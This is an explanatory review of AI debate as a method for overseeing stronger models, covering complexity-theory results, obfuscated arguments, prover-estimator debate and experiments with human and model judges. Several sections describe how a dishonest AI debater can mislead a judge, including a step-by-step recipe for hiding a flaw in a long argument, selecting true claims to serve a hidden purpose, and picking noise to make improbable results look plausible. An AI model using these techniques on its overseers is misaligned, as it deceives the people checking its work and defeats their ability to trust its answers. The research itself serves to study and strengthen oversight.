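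Alice may also say only true things with a hidden purpose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many arguments can support a correct verdict, so debaters can choose which true claims to make, how to frame them and in what order. For debate with cross-examination, they measure a trade-off between succeeding at the task and disclosing information about a hidden variable. In the bus debate, Alice could argue honestly for the right answer but take all her examples from cities that use the same ticketing company. The council would reach the right verdict and also form a good opinion of that company. Theorem 1 doesn't cover such side effects, because it concerns only who wins.

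Some facts can't be shown to the judge, like the result of Irving and colleagues' unrevealed coin toss. Suppose both debaters saw the coin land. Alice says "heads" and Bob says "tails". The judge H receives only the question and their statements, and either debater can make the same statements whichever way the coin landed. Optimal play therefore gives the same winner in both cases, so one verdict is wrong. A longer debate doesn't help. Neither does cross-examination, because a liar's copies can all say "tails".

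If neither debater saw how the coin landed, the honest answer is that nobody can know, and a judge can reward a debater for saying so. But a debater who did see it could give the same answer to hide a result that hurts their case.

Few facts are as isolated as the coin, because most events leave records. If a city's bus ridership fell last year, timetables and ticket sales may help show why. But no record can show what ridership would have been if the buses had been free. Subjective questions may have no true answer at all. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) uses questions for which neither the judge nor the debaters have a true answer. The researchers couldn't score verdicts as right or wrong, so they measured the models' beliefs before the debates and checked whether the winner had argued for a position it held.

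The loss of perfect information alone weakens the comparison with quantifier games only moderately. Designers of AI debate can give both debaters the same files and decide what each may see, so they can avoid most cases of private evidence and use secrecy where it helps. They can't do anything about the coin, but a judge working alone or with a single adviser couldn't settle that question either. The comparison is weaker for disputes between people, where the side that holds the contract often decides who reads it.

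### When chance makes a move

A game can involve chance without hiding anything, because everyone can watch a coin being tossed. In his 1985 paper "Games Against Nature", the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou replaced Bob's moves with public coin tosses. In this kind of game, the answer to a question is "yes" if Alice can win with a probability of at least one half.

If a coin sets y before Alice chooses z, she still wins every time by copying y's value. If she must choose z first, she sets x true and wins half the time, so the answer is "yes". She would always lose in that order if Bob set y instead of the coin.

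The answer for a particular formula can therefore change, but the complexity class doesn't. As Feigenbaum explains, games against nature can be used to decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, just like games against a perfect opponent. They don't go beyond PSPACE because a program can still explore the game one line of play at a time, averaging the two branches wherever a coin decides. The class also stays the same if Alice's chance of winning must be at least two thirds for "yes" and at most one third for "no".

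Irving and colleagues point out that if the steps of a long simulation are random, a dishonest debater, Alice, can win the halving game by choosing the noise so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable.

Suppose a simulated bus network starts with 50,000 passengers a day, and each day the number rises or falls by 100 with equal probability. After 100 days, it will be within 2,000 of where it started about 96% of the time. Alice claims that it reaches 60,000, which requires a rise every day and has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. She says the number on day 50 is 55,000. Whichever half Bob challenges, they keep halving the period until they are disputing a single day, on which Alice claims the number rose by 100. The judge agrees that this can happen, so Alice wins.

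Bob can't object merely that Alice's sequence of rises and falls is improbable, because every sequence of 100 days is equally improbable, including the one an honest debater would report. He needs a summary statistic that reveals her dishonesty, such as the number of rises, which should be near 50. Irving and colleagues expect honest debaters to find such a statistic in some cases, but doubt that one always exists.

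Irving and colleagues consider two other remedies but leave the problem open. The first is to fix the random numbers in advance as part of the question. The simulation is then deterministic and Theorem 1 applies again, but the debaters have to work out exactly what follows from those numbers. Irving and colleagues think practical systems probably couldn't learn to do this, especially in a chaotic environment, where a tiny early difference can greatly change what happens later. The second is to let Bob present another plausible run, perhaps one that ends at 45,000, as evidence that single runs can't settle the question. But a liar could use a freak run in the same way against an honest, typical one.

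The debaters could argue about an average over many runs instead. By halving the set of disputed runs each round, they can narrow a dispute over the average of a million runs to a single run in 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues note that debaters would have to calculate the average for each subset and describe the subsets in terms the judge understands.

For a short simulation, the slips of paper are another solution. Alice and Bob each write "true" or "false" for every day without seeing the other's slip, and the number of passengers rises if the slips match. If either chooses at random, each day is a fair toss, so Alice can't arrange a hundred rises in a row. They could do this for 100 days but not for 2¹⁰⁰. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed protocols for computations with random steps, in which the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of simulation even if the liar can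 do exponentially more. These protocols cover only computations of polynomial length, so they don't fix the halving game for exponentially long simulations with noise.

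## What if neither debater can find the best move?

Theorem 1 assumes that the debaters play optimally, however long it takes them to find the best moves, but real debaters have limited time. If the winning move takes too long to find, the side that should win can lose, so we can no longer infer the answer from who wins.

Irving and others raised this problem early on. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a liar can create it on purpose, even in ordinary English, with what they called an obfuscated argument. An obfuscated argument is a false one whose flaw neither debater can locate, though both may know that a flaw exists.

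### Which side of X is the factor on?

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors.

Suppose Bob says, correctly, that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. He argues that a certain lemma is true and that it guarantees the primality test's result. Alice says there are no such factors. In a slightly tidied version of Barnes and Christiano's example, she picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. She can stop at the square root because a number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than that. She chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the smaller prime is equally likely to be above or below X.

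Bob knows that exactly one of Alice's claims is false, but he doesn't know which. If he could always tell, he could keep halving the range and find the factor in about a thousand rounds. If he guesses each time, his chance of finding it is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Alice can likewise say that one of the two steps in his argument must be wrong, but that she can't tell which.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge. Bob could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is far easier than factoring a huge number. If his proof had a flaw, Alice should have found it, whereas nobody could expect him to find the flaw in hers. Barnes and Christiano worry more about obfuscated arguments that lack such an obvious difference in difficulty.

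### A recipe for hiding a flaw

The general method needs only a supply of claims that are as likely to be true as false. Suppose Alice must defend a false conclusion G, and neither debater knows whether P is true. She claims P and also P ⇒ G ("if P, then G"), which is false only if P is true and G is false. Since G is false, exactly one of her two claims is false, and which one depends on whether P is true.

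She can hide the flaw better by defending each claim in the same way, using two more uncertain claims, Q and R. She supports P with Q ⇒ P and (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P. She supports P ⇒ G with R ⇒ (P ⇒ G) and (R ⇒ (P ⇒ G)) ⇒ (P ⇒ G).

| If P is | and | the only false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| False | Q is true | Q ⇒ P |
| False | Q is false | (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P |
| True | R is true | R ⇒ (P ⇒ G) |
| True | R is false | (R ⇒ (P ⇒ G)) ⇒ (P ⇒ G) |

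Each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds, one of 1,024 claims is false, and a judge who checks a hundred of them has only about a 10% chance of finding it.

People wouldn't say these sentences in a debate about icebergs, so Barnes and Christiano also give a version of the recipe for ordinary arguments. Alice looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The subclaim must give her answer real support and sound like something an honest debater would say. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports her answer, and defends both points using the same method. After many rounds, she either is defending something true or has collected enough useful falsehoods to make her answer easy to defend.

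Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and they published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In the early rounds of these arguments, it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it other than reading every claim. Barnes told a reader that they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The evidence is therefore limited to one team's own examples of one kind of puzzle, although the team had been trying to make debate work.

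### What the judge sees

An honest argument can look the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. The judge sees a long argument in which one mistake could ruin the conclusion. One debater says it is sound, and the other says it contains a mistake but can't say where. Every step the judge checks is correct if the argument is honest, but almost every step is also correct if it is obfuscated.

The judge can't simply distrust long and delicate arguments, because the honest arguments in the physics debates were also long and delicate. Asking whether Alice reached her answer through the argument she presents doesn't help much either, because an honest expert may have used shortcuts that a layperson wouldn't accept, and so must construct a different argument for the debate.

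Bob can also try to show that nobody could find a flaw in an argument like Alice's. This works for RSA-2048, where he can point to the difficulty of factoring. In physics, he may have only an expert's intuition that he can't explain step by step.

### From PSPACE to MA

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in a complexity class called MA. The letters stand for Merlin, who supplies a proof, and Arthur, who checks it in polynomial time and may toss coins. A problem is in MA if Arthur can meet two conditions:

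- If the answer is "yes", there exists a proof of polynomial length that Arthur accepts with a probability above 2/3.
- If the answer is "no", Arthur accepts every proof of that length with a probability below 1/3.

MA is NP with a checker that can toss coins. It allows one "there exists" quantifier followed by coin tosses, whereas PSPACE allows a long alternation of "there exists" and "for all".

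This conclusion applies to people only by analogy. A reader suggested that each debater begin by writing out a full argument in language the judge understands, so that the other can look for an unsupported step. Barnes agreed that this works and is close to how she would run debates in practice. But the debaters must have time to write the whole argument, which limits it to polynomial length and rules out the exponentially long arguments that debate was meant to handle.

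### Do formal games have the same problem?

Players in a formal quantifier game can also miss the best move if their time is limited. For example, the claim that the number RSA-2048 has no factor between 1 and itself is a formal statement that begins with "for all d". Bob, who disputes the claim, has a winning move, which is to name a factor, and the referee could check it with one division. He loses because he can't find one, even though the rules are clear, the claim is unambiguous and the referee is perfect.

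Natural language makes the problem worse in two ways. First, a formal game is hard only if someone chose a hard formula before play started, whereas in an English debate Alice chooses her own subclaims and can make an easy question hard. Second, a physicist may know the right answer from a short argument that has little in common with Alice's, and so know that Alice's argument is wrong without knowing where. The theorem's assumption of optimal play is unrealistic in both settings, but a liar has far more freedom to exploit that in an informal debate.

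### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids obfuscation much as that reader suggested. Alice writes out every step of her argument, including her predictions of human verdicts, and Bob points to a wrong one. Each step is small enough for a person to judge, and Bob can predict the verdict, so he can go through the steps until he finds one that fails.

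For an argument with T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. Alice can also devise the argument herself, so the protocol covers problems in MA whose proofs depend on human verdicts, provided that small changes in those verdicts don't affect the result much.

The main condition is that a complete argument exists in steps small enough for a person to follow, and that it isn't too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this model, gives a reason to expect that such an argument exists. If human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, translating the AI's reasoning into human steps should lengthen it only polynomially. But polynomial growth can still make the argument too long to write. If the length is squared, a million steps for the AI become a trillion for a person.

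Writing out only the disputed part of an argument saves a lot of writing, but makes obfuscation possible again. Suppose Alice's reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge. The full argument has a million steps, but if Bob picks one of the original thousand and Alice expands only that one, she writes just 2,000. However, Bob must pick from steps that people can't judge directly, and it's possible that neither debater knows which is wrong. In the worst case, he has to check all thousand expansions.

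The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem her argument relies on. In the RSA-2048 debate, he could multiply two large primes of his own and ask her whether the smaller one is above or below some number X. Bob would know the answer because he chose the primes, but Alice could only guess, which would show that she had no basis for her claims. The post also mentions cases where this approach fails.

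### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Two years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave Bob a task that he can do without locating the flaw. Alice, the "prover", splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the "estimator", states how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in the next round. In each round, she scores if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his earlier one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a human verdict replaces his new estimates.

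Suppose Alice has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, and a person judges whether the subclaim is true. She gains 0.1 if it is, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it isn't. On average she gains nothing, so obfuscation doesn't help her.

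The proof shows that, whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with not much more computing power whose probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth on average. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting any error that Alice could detect, and a limited number of corrections is enough. Making these corrections would require the true answers, so the proof shows that a good Bob exists but not how to find him. The computation he needs also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10.

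An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answer to every subclaim she uses and her argument is stable. Stability means that, for some modest number ρ, if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, then the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated.

Without stability, Bob can cheat. Suppose all ten of Alice's subclaims are true and together prove her conclusion. Bob again says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but each estimate is off by only 0.1, so Alice earns little by exposing any of them. The protocol can't distinguish a sound argument of this kind from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as an error on the side of safety. (Their first version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three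 researchers, now among the authors, found and fixed the mistake.)

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarised the protocol. Barnes praised the mathematics in response but wrote that the protocol didn't solve her original examples. She had wanted a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and rejecting both doesn't do that. Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes two debaters with similar knowledge, and that Bob may have no defence against a stronger or very different model.

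Training also may not produce the Bob that the proof describes. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters as provers and estimators on questions about long passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the provers barely improved, and subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. These models are tiny by current standards, and Guan and Hou don't consider the result a refutation. They didn't test obfuscation because the training failed even without it.

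### Two thirds of the papers, or 50 out of 99

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In their example, Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most papers on the subject are correct and support it.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, meet this standard. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1/4 chance of picking a lie. Ten random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

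Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers meet the standard. A single lie is enough to give her a false majority, and Bob has only a 2% chance of finding it if he checks one of the 50 at random. To be sure that she isn't lying, he must check all 50.

| Papers Alice counts in support, out of 99 | Fewest lies if her conclusion is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | Sensitivity |
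|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the argument's sensitivity, which is 1 divided by the chance in the previous column. Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which extends this idea to any rule for combining subclaims. It can be described as a game between Alice and Bob. Alice lies about enough subclaims to reverse the conclusion, and Bob picks one subclaim to check. If both use their best random strategies, Bob finds a lie with probability 1/ρ, where ρ is the sensitivity. This ρ is also the smallest value that satisfies the definition of stability.

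If a conclusion requires all q of its subclaims to be true, a single lie could be in any of them, so the sensitivity is q. But an argument with only one premise has a sensitivity of 1, because Bob knows where to look. Sensitivity therefore measures how hard a lie is to find, and an argument can have low sensitivity even if it has very little support.

The protocol uses this measure at every step. Alice splits her claim and states which subclaims are true. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, she loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that give him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a lie, and Alice must split that one. After d rounds, a person judges the subclaim the debaters have reached.

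Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching Alice if her original answer is false, so it takes around ρᵈ debates to catch her reliably. With a limit of 4 and three rounds, his chance is at least 1 in 64, and about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, the full tree has 970,299 endings.

This is a large reduction, but it doesn't restore the PSPACE result. In the setting Li and colleagues consider standard, the whole tree has polynomial size, so debaters could in principle write it out.

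The new protocol has several advantages over prover-estimator debate. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, while the estimator in the earlier protocol had to adapt to a particular prover. The guarantee applies to every question, not just on average. Bob also doesn't need to know as much as Alice. He only has to understand how her subclaims combine, whereas in Theorem 1 he had to know which one was false.

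### Why no other protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that the ρᵈ requirement is close to the minimum. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who can see the whole tree and look up the human verdict at any m of its endings. They also assume that every split has sensitivity at least ρ and that every ending poses a different question.

However the checker chooses which m endings to examine, there is a set of endings whose verdicts could reverse the conclusion, but the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of examining any of them. Alice can argue the same way whether or not those verdicts favour her, so a checker who examines none of them can't tell which is the case. To be right at least 95% of the time in both cases, the checker must examine at least 0.9ρᵈ endings, or 58 in the example with a limit of 4 and three rounds.

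This count includes the verdicts that Bob predicts for himself, so doubly-efficient debate is no exception. It needs only one verdict from a person, but Bob has to go through the whole argument first.

The proof treats human judgment as a black box. Other results about interactive proofs avoid such limits by using the computation's code. Li and colleagues doubt those methods could work here, because someone would have to write down the program that human judgment follows.

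### Is stability a fair demand?

Li and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement for arguments that depend on fuzzy human judgments. If each step is a little uncertain, a conclusion that depends on all of them isn't very secure. *How to Avoid Debate* defends a similar requirement for its single-prover protocols, and suggests meeting it by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. These methods reduce mistakes in individual verdicts but don't change the argument's structure. If five people check each step of a fifty-step argument, one false step still ruins it, and Bob still has only a 1 in 50 chance of picking that step.

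The demand also discourages debaters from overstating their case. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, an honest Alice can't safely claim a majority, but she can claim that between 40 and 60 papers support it. That claim is false only if at least 11 of her 99 statements are wrong, so the sensitivity falls from 50 to 9. The range also describes the evidence better, but it is less useful to someone who has to act on a majority, such as a council that will make its buses free only if the benefits exceed the costs.

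Some good arguments, such as mathematical proofs, can't be softened in this way because they need every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handing mathematical subclaims to Lean and using prover-estimator debate for the rest, but Lean can handle only claims that someone can state formally.

Contracts and laws are a harder case, because they are written in ordinary language and one phrase can matter enormously. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* mentions Robert Moses, an unelected official who drafted New York State laws and gained great power through a few key phrases that the legislators didn't notice. If a contract is safe only when all of its 1,000 clauses are safe, the claim that it is safe has a sensitivity of 1,000. If the limit on sensitivity is 4, Alice would lose with that argument even if the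 contract were perfect. Doubly-efficient debate can handle contracts only if Alice writes out the full justification for every clause.

Short arguments are much less affected. If a conclusion has two necessary premises, and each of those has two more, the sensitivity is 2 at each split, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie. Barnes points out that stability and compactness trade off, because what matters is how quickly the judge gets evidence about who is lying.

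She also thinks the honest side in the physics debates might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. This helps most when a person can judge each piece directly. Suppose Alice offers three arguments of ten steps each, and her conclusion holds if at least two are sound. If she is lying, at least two contain a false step. Bob then has a 2/3 chance of picking a bad argument and a 1/10 chance of picking its false step, or 1 in 15 overall. With a single ten-step argument, his chance would be 1 in 10, so the extra arguments that make an honest conclusion more secure also make a liar's false steps harder to find.

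Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the debate safety case, proposes studying this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the proof. A liar could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest side would have to argue about which proof is more natural for a textbook. Pfau is unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

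## What have experiments with human and model judges found?

Under Theorem 1, the winner of a debate gives the right answer if both debaters play optimally and the judge makes no mistakes. No experiment can fully meet either condition, so researchers reproduce only some features of the formal game and measure how often the judge picks the right answer.

A high score can mislead because it doesn't show whether the honest side won because lies are hard to defend, as Irving and colleagues hoped, or because this particular liar argued poorly.

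### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard reading comprehension questions about long texts. Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two of them in 2022, with people as debaters and judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the debates in these two experiments, which lasted one or two turns, did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

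Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science fiction stories. Two debaters who could read the story defended different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge saw only their arguments and the short extracts they quoted. She gave a probability for each answer, decided when to stop, and lost a few points for every extra round.

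For comparison, other judges took part in "consultancy", where a single expert argues for an answer that is right only half the time.

| Judge's accuracy | Human experts | GPT-4 as the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% of 154 | 78% of 87 |
| Consultancy | 74% of 96 | 80% of 76 |

The ten-point gap for human experts was statistically significant (p = 0.04). GPT-4 showed no such gap, partly because it fooled the judge only 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 40% for human consultants.

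Neither the debaters nor the judges played optimally. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict and found that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of them. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In a quarter, the judge had stopped after one round, before the honest debater could answer a lie. Better debaters should make fewer of these mistakes, but they might also find strategies for lying that these debaters missed.

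*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when debaters improve. The debaters were language models. The strongest, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds, and in each round both sides wrote at the same time, using at most 150 words each.

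| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate brought the human judges close to the accuracy of people who have the story. Khan and colleagues put that accuracy at 89% or more, and a model judge with the story got 92.5%.

Choosing more persuasive drafts made verdicts more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The extra persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the right answer. Among the experiments with a hidden story, this result is the most direct support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Still, picking the best of 16 drafts is far from optimal play, and the models' earlier training had inclined them to honesty.

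Longer debates didn't help, although the theory suggests they should. In a test of debates with up to six rounds, model judges did best after one or two, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo got significantly worse after the second. Letting human judges ask questions between rounds made no difference to their accuracy.

### How much did the quotations contribute?

In both experiments, software compared each quotation with the story and marked the exact matches. This restores one feature of the formal game, because the judge can check easily and with certainty whether the story contains the quoted words.

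Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judges were most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Letting debaters argue in their own words therefore helped the lying debater more than the honest one. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without it, a liar could make up a different story, and a judge who hasn't read the real one couldn't tell.

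Quotations explain only part of the benefit of debate. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5%, yet the judges of debates were right more often. When an opponent who has read the story doesn't dispute a claim, the judge has some reason to believe it even without a quotation. Consultants had no opponent, so they had to quote more.

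Even when a quotation is verified, the judge still has to draw the conclusion from it. Michael and colleagues found that in 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, the liar had exploited a false intuition the judge held. Unlike a formal referee, which has to follow the result of its own test, a model judge can also disregard the check on quotations. Khan and colleagues told model judges to trust only verified quotations, but some of them sometimes believed unverified ones.

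### When the judge has the same information

Debaters who have read a story can help a judge just by telling her what it says. To test whether debate can also help in other ways, Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks in 2024, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, only the debaters could see the text. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters but was usually a weaker model.

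Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. It also beat letting the judge answer alone on tasks where a text was hidden from the judge, though giving the judge the text worked even better. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over the judge alone.

Kenton and colleagues also point out that consultancy is easy to beat, since the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. When they let consultants choose their answer, judges found them equally convincing whether the choice was right or wrong. In a debate where one debater could choose its answer, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice than they were with consultants, and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

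Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked whether debate could produce labels for training. A "proposer" solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a "critic" agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge labels it right or wrong. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. They scored the labels by macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

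They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves (last two columns).

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
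| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are significant, although the one for Qwen3.5-122B falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted also fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it.

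In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. These judges tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were testimony. This failure can't occur in the theorem, because its referee runs the same computation whatever the players say. The explanation is still a hypothesis, since there were only five pairings.

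The critic's first message produced almost all the gain. Adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the three successful pairings. The benefit came from one claim and one reply, without the long alternation of quantifiers that lets debate decide any problem in PSPACE. Longer exchanges might matter more on questions where a single objection is too hard to assess.

The critic was also free to agree, which made this a weaker contest than the one between Alice and Bob. One commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the work, wrote that the format sounded more like a grader with extra assistance than an adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial. They didn't train anything on the labels, so the experiment shows only that the labels got more accurate.

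### Judges with biases and beliefs of their own

No experiment can supply the error-free referee of a formal game, but several have measured their judges' errors. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were overconfident and preferred longer arguments, even when those arguments were worse. Some also changed their verdict when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order, and GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in both contradictory verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight model judges and found that the more accurate ones were less sensitive to order, but order affected all eight.

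Voting gives a rough idea of how many errors are random. When Khan and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo on each debate, errors fell by 19%, and further votes didn't help. Most of this judge's mistakes were therefore systematic.

Prior beliefs are another source of systematic error. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied these beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. A judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

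An unusual rule dealt with ambiguity by requiring each debater to keep to one general position, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Otherwise, two models that tend to be honest might have ended up saying the same thing in different words. The debates had no source text and no quotation check.

The researchers ran five experiments with 507 people, about half of whom began with a false general belief about their topic. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among people who heard from a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

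The rise from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people is good evidence that debates can correct mistaken beliefs. But with so few people, the final 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point lead over the consultancy group could also be due to chance. Combining the judges' verdicts in groups and weighting them by confidence worked better, with a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in a group brought no further improvement.

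The model judges had a different starting point, because they probably knew many of the facts already.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes (p = 0.044) |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No (p = 0.068) |
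| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes (p < 0.01) |

The paper's title contrasts humans with weaker AI models in how much their accuracy improved. After the debates, every judge in the table except Gemma was still far more accurate than the people were. A judge that starts at 93% accuracy has little room to improve, but its accuracy can fall a lot if a skilled argument for the wrong side persuades it.

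Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false belief. When the assigned belief was true, debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4%. When it was false, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that sticks to its assigned belief may be following instructions.

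Panels of model judges behaved much as the theory of shared errors would suggest. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges often switched to the majority's verdict during discussion, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels that mixed different models and personas, minority judges switched more often when they were wrong.

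### Is debate better than trusting the model?

An AI adviser in ordinary use is right more often than not, so judges could do fairly well just by believing it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that an oversight method should have to beat this strategy.

Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that careful questioning of the model contributed. On factual questions, however, conversations that led to a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 human turns against 5.6 for wrong answers, and people who didn't chat at all were the most accurate. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the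 model's. This works only while people know enough to catch some of the model's mistakes. The reanalysis found no such pattern on questions about long stories, where people had no relevant knowledge of their own.

In a new experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which is significantly less. People who also read one argument for each answer, a very short debate, were right 73% of the time, which isn't significantly different from the model alone. This format allowed no rebuttals, so it tests little of what debate is supposed to offer.

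In the main experiment, which did not include debate, 106 people spent several weeks working through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, so neither did better than someone who always trusted GPT-4.

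Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. When they found no evidence against the answer, many took that as support for it. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions about its wrong answers would have steered a non-expert towards the truth.

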